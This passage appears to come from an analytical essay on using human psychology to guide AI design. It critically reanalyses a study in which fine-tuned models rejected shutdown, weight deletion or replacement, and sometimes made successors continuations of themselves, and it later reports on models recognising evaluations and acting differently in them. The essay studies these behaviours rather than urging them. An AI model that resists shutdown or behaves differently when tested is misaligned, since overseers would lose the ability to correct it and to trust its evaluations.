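Anthropic also had a psychiatrist assess an early version of Mythos Preview over about 20 hours. The psychiatrist described its personality as consistent with "a relatively healthy neurotic organization". But Anthropic states that the psychiatrist used such concepts to interpret the sessions, not as evidence that the model has the same processes as people. The assessment therefore describes how the model's replies read to a clinician, and gives a developer no reason to expect that what helps an anxious patient would help the model.

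### Training models on what "I" refers to

The constitution's concern about self-continuity depends on what a model treats as itself. A person who fears death has one body to lose, but the word "I" in a model's output could refer to its weights, the program now running or something else. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026), the computer scientists Hao and Ho tested what happens when training settles what "I" refers to.

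Hao and Ho built on an earlier experiment by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), *The Consciousness Cluster*. They report that training models to claim that they were conscious was enough to produce related preferences about being shut down, having their weights deleted, keeping memories, being monitored and having autonomy. The result appeared in a variety of models. It shows that training a model to make one claim about itself can change its answers on several other subjects, but not that any of the models was conscious. The persona selection model would predict this, since characters who call themselves conscious usually care what happens to them.

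Chua and colleagues changed what the models said about the self. Hao and Ho instead changed what the self was supposed to be, using five self-conceptions:

| Self-conception | What "I" refers to | Proposal that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact set of trained values | Replace the weights and delete every copy |
| Instance | The program now running | End the program and start a new one |
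| Family | The whole series of related models | Delete the rest of the series and develop no more |
| Goal | The objective, whatever it is | Replace the objective |
| Preference | The stable preferences, whatever they are | Replace the preferences |

For each self-conception, Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about identity and had Claude models turn them into 1,200 short dialogues. The answers stated what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self and when that self ends. They contained no wishes, intentions, value judgments or mentions of consciousness, and another model checked every dialogue for such content. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned five models with public weights on each set, producing 25 trained versions.

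The researchers tested each version by asking it to approve or decline the proposals in the table. Each proposal stated that the operator left the decision to the model and that both options met the team's requirements, so the model had no practical reason to prefer one. They collected 64 answers to each proposal from every version.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Hao and Ho report that each self-conception made models more likely to reject the proposal that would end it, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference. They also asked models which parts of the current system a second deployment should keep, and counted how often a model ranked its own part first or in its top three. Across all three measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

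They describe the increases as changes from the original models, but their results for individual models don't support that. The table averages those results across the five models.

| Self-conception | Original models rejected | Models trained on it rejected | Models trained on the other four rejected | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% | 45 points |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% | 52 points |
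| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% | 27 points |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% | 8 points |
| Preference | 97% | 91% | 67% | 24 points |

The reported increases are close to the gap between models trained on one self-conception and models trained on the other four. Compared with the original models, rejection of the matching proposal rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family, did not change for goal, and fell by 6 points for preference. The figure of 72 out of 75 also fits the comparison between trained models. Compared with the original models, rejection rose in 15 of 25 cases, stayed the same in 3 and fell in 7.

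The two comparisons answer different questions. Comparing the trained versions with each other removes any general effect of fine-tuning, so it gives good evidence that the content of a self-conception matters. But a developer who wants to know whether training will make a model harder to modify needs to compare the trained model with the original. Models trained to identify with their preferences were slightly less likely to protect those preferences than before training. They stand out only because the other kinds of training lowered resistance much more.

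The second comparison is less reliable because the original gpt-oss model refused to answer most of these questions, and its rejection rate for changes to its goal comes from only 9 usable answers. Without gpt-oss, the rejection rate rises by about 16 points for changes to the goal and stays almost the same for changes to preferences. The other four original models already rejected changes to their preferences 98% of the time, so there was almost no room for an increase.

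The effects on other parts of the system were mixed. In 14 of the 20 pairings of a self-conception with a proposal to end something else, models became more willing to approve the proposal. Family training had the largest such effect, lowering rejection of the other four proposals by 26 to 56 points compared with the original models. This is good evidence that talk of a self doesn't always make a model defend everything about itself. However, training on the instance or preference self-conception raised rejection of ending the model family by 33 points, nearly as much as family training did, so the effect is only partly specific to what the model learned to call "I".

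Wording also strongly affected the results of the question about a second deployment. The original option for family was an archive of earlier versions, and models trained on the family self-conception put it in their top three only about 5% of the time. Hao and Ho considered this a weak stand-in for the family, which continues whether or not anyone keeps an archive. When they changed the option to the model series itself, including planned successors, the figure rose to 90%, compared with 20% for the original models. The gains they report for family on this question match the results from the new wording. Their reason for the change is sensible, but the result would have looked like a failure with the original wording.

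### Copies and successors

Models often run as identical copies, but no person has ever had to decide whether an exact duplicate of themselves would be an acceptable replacement. Hao and Ho told each model that another deployment had the same weights, memories, goal and preferences. They asked whether that deployment was the model itself and whether it could take over while the current one was shut down and its weights deleted. They also asked about replacement by an unrelated system and about making an unneeded extra copy.

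| Self-conception | Called the identical deployment itself | Approved replacement by it | Approved replacement by an unrelated system | Approved an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | Below 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

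Models trained on the weights self-conception usually refused to let anyone permanently delete their weights, but usually accepted deletion if an identical copy would survive elsewhere. This follows from the definition they had learned, under which the self ends only when no copy remains. A designer reasoning from how people behave might have expected them to resist deletion either way, because most people would not agree to die just because a duplicate would live on. Models trained on the instance self-conception, under which every copy is someone else, responded more as people would.

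The increase in self-copying is less consistent. Four of the five original models approved an extra copy of themselves at most 3% of the time, and training raised that rate. But the original Gemma model approved 69% of the time, and every kind of training in the table lowered that to 12% or less. The trained models also became more willing to approve copies of unrelated systems, so part of the rise came from a greater tolerance for copying in general.

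Hao and Ho then told each model that it was developing its own successor and asked how to configure it. The original models chose to have the successor take instructions from the operator in 96% of answers. Models trained on the family, goal or preference self-conceptions chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the prompt contains no instruction on that point and leaves the decision to the model. The answers therefore show a changed preference rather than disobedience, though developers should still take that change seriously.

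All of these results come from choices the models made in short written scenarios. No model had access to tools or to its own weights, and none tried to copy itself or avoid shutdown. The study is a preprint, and the researchers trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also don't know whether the effects would survive further training.

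The cause is also unclear. The training data contained no claim that ceasing to exist is bad, so the models must have picked up that idea elsewhere, most likely from human writing, in which almost everyone tries to stay alive. A model could also be working out what a system with the stated definition would choose, without applying the definition to itself. To check this, researchers could train a model on the same statements about a different system, then ask it about its own weights. If its answers favored protecting its weights just as much, the first-person wording would not explain the result.

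### What the human analogies predicted

People protect what they identify with, and a designer who expected the same of models would have been partly right. Compared with the original models, the prediction held on average for three of the five self-conceptions. For goals, the average did not change, although it rose when the unreliable gpt-oss results were excluded. For preferences, the original models already resisted change so often that the experiment had little chance of finding an increase.

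The same designer would probably have wrongly assumed that a description without wishes or values is harmless, as telling someone a fact about their body usually is. They would probably also have expected a self-protective model to resist any shutdown, but for most of these models resistance depended on whether a copy survived. Common sense about people was a reasonable source of hypotheses, but only the experiment could show which of them held for a model.

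Similar experiments could test Anthropic's claims, based on human analogies, that a secure identity improves judgment and that endorsed values withstand pressure better than imposed ones. Researchers could train versions of a model that differ only in one of these traits and compare what each version does when a task is failing or a user is trying to manipulate it. They would need to measure actions as well as answers, since Mythos Preview's stated preferences poorly predicted which tasks it chose.

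## What a human effect should show before it guides AI design

Common sense about people predicted some of what models did after training on a self-conception, but it got the rest wrong. Designers will keep borrowing ideas from psychology anyway, so they need a way to decide how far to trust each one. Four questions can help:

1. Has the effect survived preregistered close replications by independent teams, with enough participants to detect it?
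2. Is it large and general enough to matter to the decision?
3. Do researchers know its cause, and is there reason to expect that cause in the model?
4. Does the effect appear in the model the designer will use, across wordings and versions, in behavior that nobody trained directly?

The first question requires independent teams because priming replications rarely succeeded unless an original author took part. The idea of grading evidence by how ready it is for use comes from *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* (IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The question about causes draws on the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of extrapolation. The requirement to vary wordings and versions follows *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models. The combined standard for AI design is inferred from this work, and nobody has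 tested whether designers who follow it make better decisions.

### Evidence readiness levels

In 2020, when other behavioral scientists were advising governments on COVID-19, IJzerman and colleagues argued that much of the research behind such advice wasn't ready for use. They proposed a scale for behavioral evidence similar to NASA's, which rates technologies from 1, for basic principles that researchers have reliably observed, to 9, for systems that have flown successful missions. The right-hand column of this table adapts their scale to AI, which they did not discuss.

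| Level | Step in public policy | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the problem with those who will apply the solution | Agree with the developers on which behavior should change |
| 2 | Consult people in the target setting | Study conversations in which the problem occurs |
| 3 | Review the research and check it for bias | Review the human studies and their replications |
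| 4 | Check that materials and measures are valid in the setting | Check that prompts and scoring capture the intended behavior |
| 5 | Weigh benefits and harms with local experts | Consider what else the change could affect |
| 6 | Estimate the effect in a pilot sample | Test one version of the model |
| 7 | Test how the effect varies when stakes are low | Vary the wordings, tasks and versions |
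| 8 | Do the same when stakes are higher | Test realistic work with real tools, under supervision |
| 9 | Apply the finding and keep evaluating it | Release the model and monitor it |

A review of published studies reaches level 3 at most, because statistical corrections don't remove all the bias. IJzerman and colleagues call advice at level 3 or below "educated guesses" and reserve confidence for level 7, where researchers have tested and replicated a finding in representative settings. On the adapted scale, even a perfectly replicated human effect reaches only level 3 as a guide to a language model, because nobody has yet tested the model.

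Their complaints about psychology are also why the second question is about generality. Many studies recruit students in rich Western countries, use a narrow range of materials, and measure answers on questionnaires that researchers have rarely linked to behavior. An average can also hide wide variation, as it did in the priming meta-analysis.

A design change needs a larger effect to justify it if it is hard to reverse or likely to have side effects. An improvement of d = 0.1 might justify adding a line to a system prompt, which a developer can delete the next day, but it would rarely justify a round of fine-tuning that could alter other behavior as well.

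IJzerman and colleagues also argue that words like "may" and "could" convey uncertainty poorly, because people tend to drop these caveats in public discussion. They want scientists to state the level of evidence instead. A developer could do the same in a design document, for example by writing "human evidence only, level 3" beside an assumption about how the model will respond to criticism.

### Extrapolating from people to models

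Steel studied how researchers can justify extending a causal claim from one population to another. The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that the claim holds in the new population unless there is a known reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott points out that this rule oddly lets people extrapolate more freely the less they know about the two populations, because they can name fewer differences. Someone who argues that language models will react like people because the models learned from human writing is using this rule.

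A more careful researcher would first check that the same cause operates in both populations, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose a treatment works in population A by changing one thing, which then changes another. To confirm that the same chain exists in population B, researchers would have to show that each step happens there. But then they would already know that the treatment works in B and wouldn't need the study of A.

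Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the population they can study, then compare it with the target population only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If every influence on the outcome has to pass through a late stage, similarity at that stage is evidence that no earlier difference has blocked the effect.

His main example is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Feeding it to people to find out which animal they resemble would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process it. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product of the first very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, that product attached to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory.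 They concluded that rats were the better guide to humans. A difference at a single step was enough to remove the effect in mice, even though rats and mice look like close substitutes.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three ways populations can differ. They may have different amounts of something that changes the size of an effect, as when smaller classes help more in schools with better teachers. The same factor may work differently, as when extra lessons help students in one place but embarrass them in another. Or the causal path may be missing from one population. All three differences are possible between people and language models. A single sentence can make up much of a model's context, a model may treat a description meant to reassure as an instruction, and a human process such as physical tiredness may have no counterpart in a model.

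Process tracing could help test Anthropic's comparison between Claude and an anxious person. In Claude Mythos Preview, the "desperate" signal could be a late stage in the chain from repeated failure to cheating. Researchers could raise or lower the signal and see whether the cheating changes. If it does, the comparison would have some causal support, though the signal could still differ from anxiety in most other ways.

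Howick, Aronson and Glasziou, writing about medicine, conclude that knowing an effect's cause can reduce the problem of extrapolation but that nothing can entirely solve it. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that extrapolation doesn't require such evidence. Their position suits AI design well, because a developer can use a training method that reliably produces the desired behavior in the target model without knowing whether people respond for the same reason. The cause matters much more when there is no direct test or when someone wants to claim that the model is humanlike.

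Developers also have an advantage over most researchers who extrapolate, because they can often try the intervention on a copy of the model. Khosrowi notes that Steel's method struggles to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the target population. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them up, and some people use them as fishing nets. Where nobody has received a net, there are no data on what people will do with one, so Khosrowi suggests asking them. A language model's answer would be a weaker guide, since Mythos Preview's stated preferences poorly predicted its choices.

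### What a direct test should include

Testing an effect with one prompt on one model is rarely enough to justify using it in AI design. Lin describes a report of humanlike moral preferences in GPT models. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. In other research, trivial changes such as extra spaces or different punctuation shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Lin also warns that evidence of reliability expires with each new version of a model, so developers need to repeat important tests after an update.

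The test should also check whether the model is acting out a famous result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear everyone else in a group give the same wrong answer before saying which of several lines matches another. About a third of people go along with the group. Bose gave three language models transcripts in which other agents had all given the wrong answer. Some prompts named the Asch experiment, and others presented an ordinary group task. In another version, the task was to match strings of invented symbols instead of lines.

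| Model | Lines, experiment not named | Lines, experiment named | Invented symbols, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |

A researcher who tested gpt-oss only with the experiment named would conclude that it conforms far more than people do, but it never conformed without the name. In some replies, the model stated the correct answer and then said it would follow the group. Bose acknowledges that the name may work as an instruction to conform, even if the model doesn't connect the task with the published study. Either way, the named version is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a mistaken majority in ordinary work.

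When the prompt named the experiment and included a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of cases with lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols. An effect that nearly disappears when the material is unfamiliar is a poor basis for a general design rule. Bose's study is a preprint covering three models, and its method is more useful to designers than its particular percentages.

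Researchers who search for a prompt that works should also test it on scenarios they didn't use to choose it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how Manning and Horton (2025) randomly divided a set of scenarios, then used one part to choose prompts and the other to measure how well those prompts predicted people's behavior. The same division would work for testing a model's own behavior.

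Finally, the test should measure something the training did not directly teach. Developers who reward a model for saying it is patient should expect it to say so, and they learn more by giving it a frustrating task. Hao and Ho met this condition by training models only on statements about identity and then asking them to make decisions.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation shows how much a human finding can help predict a model's behavior before anyone tests the model. Suppose an effect has a 0.4 chance of appearing in the model if it is real in people and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. The second chance isn't zero because the model might show the effect for reasons unrelated to people, or might have learned the false claim that people show it.

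**Chance of the effect in the model = (0.4 × chance that the human effect is real) + (0.2 × chance that it is not)**

We start with a surprising idea that has a 0.10 chance of being true of people. The chance of finding it in the model is 0.04 + 0.18, or 0.22. One positive study with low power and flexible analysis raises the chance that the idea is true of people to only about 0.11, by the formula for the probability that a published finding is true. To see what a direct test adds, we assume it has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

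| Evidence about people | Chance that the human effect is real | Chance of the effect in the model | After a positive direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising idea | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| The idea and one fragile publication | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Strong replication | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The fragile publication barely changes the chance that the model has the effect. Strong replication raises that chance substantially, but the effect is still more likely to be absent from the model than present. Even certainty that the effect exists in people could not raise the chance above 0.40. One good test of the model changes it far more, and a negative result would reduce it from 0.22 to about 0.06.

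These inputs are all invented, and the conclusion depends on the gap between 0.4 and 0.2. If researchers had traced a shared cause, they might use 0.8 and 0.1 instead. Strong replication in people would then raise the chance of the effect in the model from 0.17 to about 0.77. Human evidence becomes valuable when there is good reason to think the model's behavior has the same cause.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects. This is limited evidence that 0.4 is too low, because GPT-4 was answering as human participants would, and a designer wants to know how the model itself will behave. GPT-4 also produced significant results where the original studies had found none. That suggests raising both numbers, which could leave the gap between them as small as before.

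The direct test on the model has to be sound as well. If researchers try many prompts and report only the one that worked, the false-positive rate might be 30% instead of 5%. A positive result would then raise a probability of 0.22 to only 0.43.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The four questions don't need equally good answers every time someone mentions psychology. Lin argues that more ambitious claims should require more evidence. Germain and Baetu, in *Extrapolation in Biomedical Research*, observe that researchers often fail to distinguish between extrapolations with different aims, which makes it hard to judge whether they are valid.

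An idea is worth testing if it is plausible and the test is easy to run, even if the idea comes from a study that failed to replicate. A developer who wonders whether "don't be a cheater" works better than "don't cheat" can compare the two prompts in an afternoon, and loses little if they perform equally well.

Choosing a training method requires more evidence, because fine-tuning affects every later conversation and can change behavior that nobody meant to change, as it did in the models trained to write insecure code. A developer should have a positive answer to the fourth question, based on a test that compares the trained model with the original and checks for side effects. Good human evidence would help but can't replace that test.

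A human finding needs the strongest evidence when someone wants to use it in place of a test or to support a claim that a system is safe. Developers sometimes make such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that evaluations provide the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry. A finding about people could help explain an evaluation result. To replace one, it would need strong answers to the first three questions, evidence from closely related models, and a traced cause that connects those models to the new one. None of the findings about priming, self-control or dissonance comes close to meeting that standard.

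### Applying the standard

| Human effect | Replication and size in people | Cause and transfer | Reasonable use in AI design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor priming | No meaningful effect on trivia scores | No known effect to transfer; expert personas rarely improved models' accuracy | None as evidence; test personas directly |
| Ego depletion | Almost nothing after short tasks; d = 0.31 to 0.35 after 30 to 40 minutes | Probably fatigue, with no known counterpart in a model | A reason to test long conversations |
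| Choice effect in dissonance | Not found in 39 laboratories | Found in GPT-4o, cause unknown | A hypothesis about prompts, not evidence of a self |
| Semantic priming | Found across 19 languages | Models also use earlier words, though perhaps in a different way | Background on word recognition, not a rule for shaping character |

Ego depletion shows why it helps to ask about causes even when a human effect is partly real. A model may well become less consistent in a long session, but Lin attributes this to the context window filling up and recent text getting more weight. A developer who believed the human explanation might insert a pause to let the model "rest", which would leave its context unchanged. A developer who suspected the context would try shortening or summarizing the conversation.

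The choice effect shows the opposite pattern, because it replicated poorly in people but appeared in GPT-4o. A developer who wants a model's opinions to stay balanced after it writes something one-sided can reasonably test whether offering a choice matters in a newer model.

Semantic priming has the strongest human evidence of the four effects but is probably the least useful for designing an AI's character. Although it replicates very well, it is a finding about word recognition, and designers usually want to know whether a model will tell the truth or admit a mistake.

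### Folk beliefs in the training text

A critic could say that it hardly matters whether an effect is real in people, because models learn false beliefs about people as well as true ones. For example, a model told that it is tired may write angrily whether or not the ego-depletion findings replicate.

This is often true, and the calculation can represent it. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of showing an effect whether or not the effect is real in people. Then the calculation gives 0.3 whatever a replication finds, so human evidence is irrelevant. A designer would do better to ask how common belief in the effect is in the training text, and whether the prompt leads the model to play a character who fits that belief.

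The objection is still no reason to skip the direct test. A folk belief may influence the stories a model writes without influencing how it checks a calculation or uses a tool. Such an effect can be narrow. In Bose's conformity results, gpt-oss followed the group only when the prompt named the experiment.

### Whether direct tests make human evidence redundant

A developer who can test the model directly may not need evidence from people for an ordinary change to a prompt. This is a harmless form of the extrapolator's circle, in which studying the target (here, the model) well enough leaves little to learn from the original population (people).

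Human evidence is still useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a team can test only 20 ideas. By the earlier figures, about eight will work in the model if the ideas come from strongly replicated effects, compared with about four if they are surprising and lack good evidence. The advantage would be smaller if the model mostly reproduces folk beliefs.

Human evidence can also affect how much confidence to place in a positive result. In the earlier table, the chance of error remaining after one positive test was 18% for a surprising idea and 9% for a strongly replicated effect. A second independent test of the model would usually help more than another study of people, but sometimes the human evidence already exists and only needs to be looked up.

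And some claims are partly about people, such as the claim that GPT-4o resembles them, so tests of the model alone can't settle them.

### Whether strict standards discard useful ideas

In *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, the head of a team that advises governments called the commentary by IJzerman and colleagues "undermining and unhelpful". *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* argues more persuasively that nobody has to launch a rocket, but governments have to act in a crisis, and imperfect evidence is better than lay intuition.

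AI developers are often in a similar position. A model will respond to insults in some way, even if no one has studied which way is best. If developers must choose before they can run a good test, a well-replicated human finding is a more sensible starting point than a designer's hunch. They should prefer a choice they can reverse, and they should record that it was a guess.

A designer who used the first question to decide which ideas to test would discard useful ones. Suppose 100 surprising ideas each have a 0.22 chance of working in the model. Rejecting all of them for lack of human evidence would lose about 22 that work. Testing all of them would find about 18 of those 22 and wrongly pass about four that don't work. When tests require few resources, it makes sense to test ideas freely and set a strict standard for adopting them.

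Later success can't fully settle how strict to be about evidence, because people may disagree about what counts as success. Collins (2023) discusses a review of 19 recommendations that behavioral scientists made in April 2020. His article is titled *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, and the title continues "if you ignore those that were not". A developer can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding before the test which result would justify keeping the change.

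### When direct tests are costly

A developer may not be able to afford to test a trait with several full training runs that differ only in that trait. Rare behavior also takes many conversations to detect. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 representative conversations with no misbehavior.

A smaller or older model is cheaper to test, but applying the results to the target model is another extrapolation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, writes that the field lacks clear principles for when a finding about the workings of one language model holds in another. He suggests comparing, among other things, whether similar components do the same job and whether they develop at similar points in pretraining. A small language model is still probably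 a better stand-in for a large one than a person is, because both models are trained in basically the same way. With a limited budget, it may be best to test many variations on small models and then repeat the few most important comparisons on the target model.

### When the model recognizes the test

A test that is easy to run can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* tested whether 12 language models could tell 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.50. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

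*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that telling models a conversation was real did not effectively convince them. Text written in the style of an AI researcher made them 13% to 27% more likely to indicate that they were in an evaluation. Psychology experiments could be especially easy to recognize because of their contrived choices and rating scales.

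Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behavior changed little when they said they were being tested. However, Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that the problem can be created and partly corrected, but not how often it arises in ordinary models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

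A positive test result is weaker evidence if a model can show the desired behavior in tests but not in real use. Suppose a model that lacks the behavior in real use would still show it in 40% of tests. A positive result would then raise the chance of a real effect only from 0.22 to 0.36.

Human psychology is a poor substitute for a reliable test of the model. Strong human evidence alone reached only 0.39 in the same calculation, and an unreliable test doesn't make the model any more like a person. Developers can instead hide the comparison in ordinary work, leave out the name and familiar materials of the original experiment, and check whether the result changes when they adjust the signals linked to recognizing a test. They can also introduce the change to a small share of real conversations, where a failure would do little harm, and compare the results with the rest.
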